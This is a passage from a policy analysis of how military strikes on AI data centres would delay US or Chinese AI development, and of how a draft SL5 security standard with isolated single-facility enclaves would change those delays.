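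In the model, the United States is much better placed to attack than China. China would need to hit many more targets in a first strike, and its armed forces are less able to fight far from home. A strike would also hurt China's own AI companies, which depend heavily on imported Nvidia chips from the same supply chain.

These results assume that the defender keeps racing whatever happens and that somebody pays to rebuild, although private investors and insurers might well refuse to finance a building that an enemy has already bombed. They also assume that AI speeds up its own research, so algorithms improve quickly and every delay is shorter. The model counts only computing capacity, so it leaves out dead researchers, lost weights and wrecked power stations. Most of the omissions suggest that a real attack would cause a longer delay. However, the model also assumes that the attacker destroys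 whatever it targets, which could overstate the delay.

### What changes at SL5

The model has no place for security levels, but the draft standard would alter two of the things that make its attacks so ineffective.

The first is the number of targets. The modeller counts a whole country's chips because a project that loses one data centre can move to another. Under the draft's single-facility rule, one successful strike could halt a developer's largest training run. If every leading American developer adopted SL5, an attacker would need to hit perhaps a dozen sites to halt all their largest runs, assuming a few enclaves per company. Halting only one company's run would delay the country by no more than that company's lead over the next, which may be only months.

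Pooling the surviving chips would also work less well, because most would be in ordinary data centres without shielding, vetted staff or an isolated network. The ban on fast links between enclaves would keep surviving SL5 sites from combining. A government could still seize all the chips and drop the SL5 rules, and it might do so after an attack on its own territory. But the weights would then leave the enclave just when a hostile state most wanted them, so a strike could make theft easier even if it didn't breach the enclave.

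The length of the delay would depend heavily on what the developer had kept elsewhere. As rough figures, a large data centre takes one to three years to build, and a model takes about three months to train.

| What survives | What the developer does next | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, keys and a spare site of similar size | Moves and carries on | Weeks if the site already meets SL5, about six months if it is only ready for conversion |
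| Weights and keys, but only smaller sites | Uses the model for research, rebuilds before training a larger one | Weeks for research, one to three years for the next big training run |
| A spare site, but no usable weights | Trains the model again | Three months or more |
| Neither | Rebuilds, then trains again | More than a year, perhaps more than three |

The six months in the first row is the Task Force's target for switching a prepared developer to SL5. The third row may be too optimistic for a company whose models do most of its research, since losing every copy of the weights would be like losing most of its scientists. If a copy survived, the company could resume that research on whatever chips were left.

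A spare copy of the weights with its own keys costs almost nothing to store, and guarding it costs far less than tunnelling into a mountain. A spare site is expensive, but the developer can use it to run finished models until it is needed. The draft standard allows both but requires neither. Before starting a war to gain a year or two, an attacker would want to know whether these spares existed, and that would be hard to find out at an SL5 developer.
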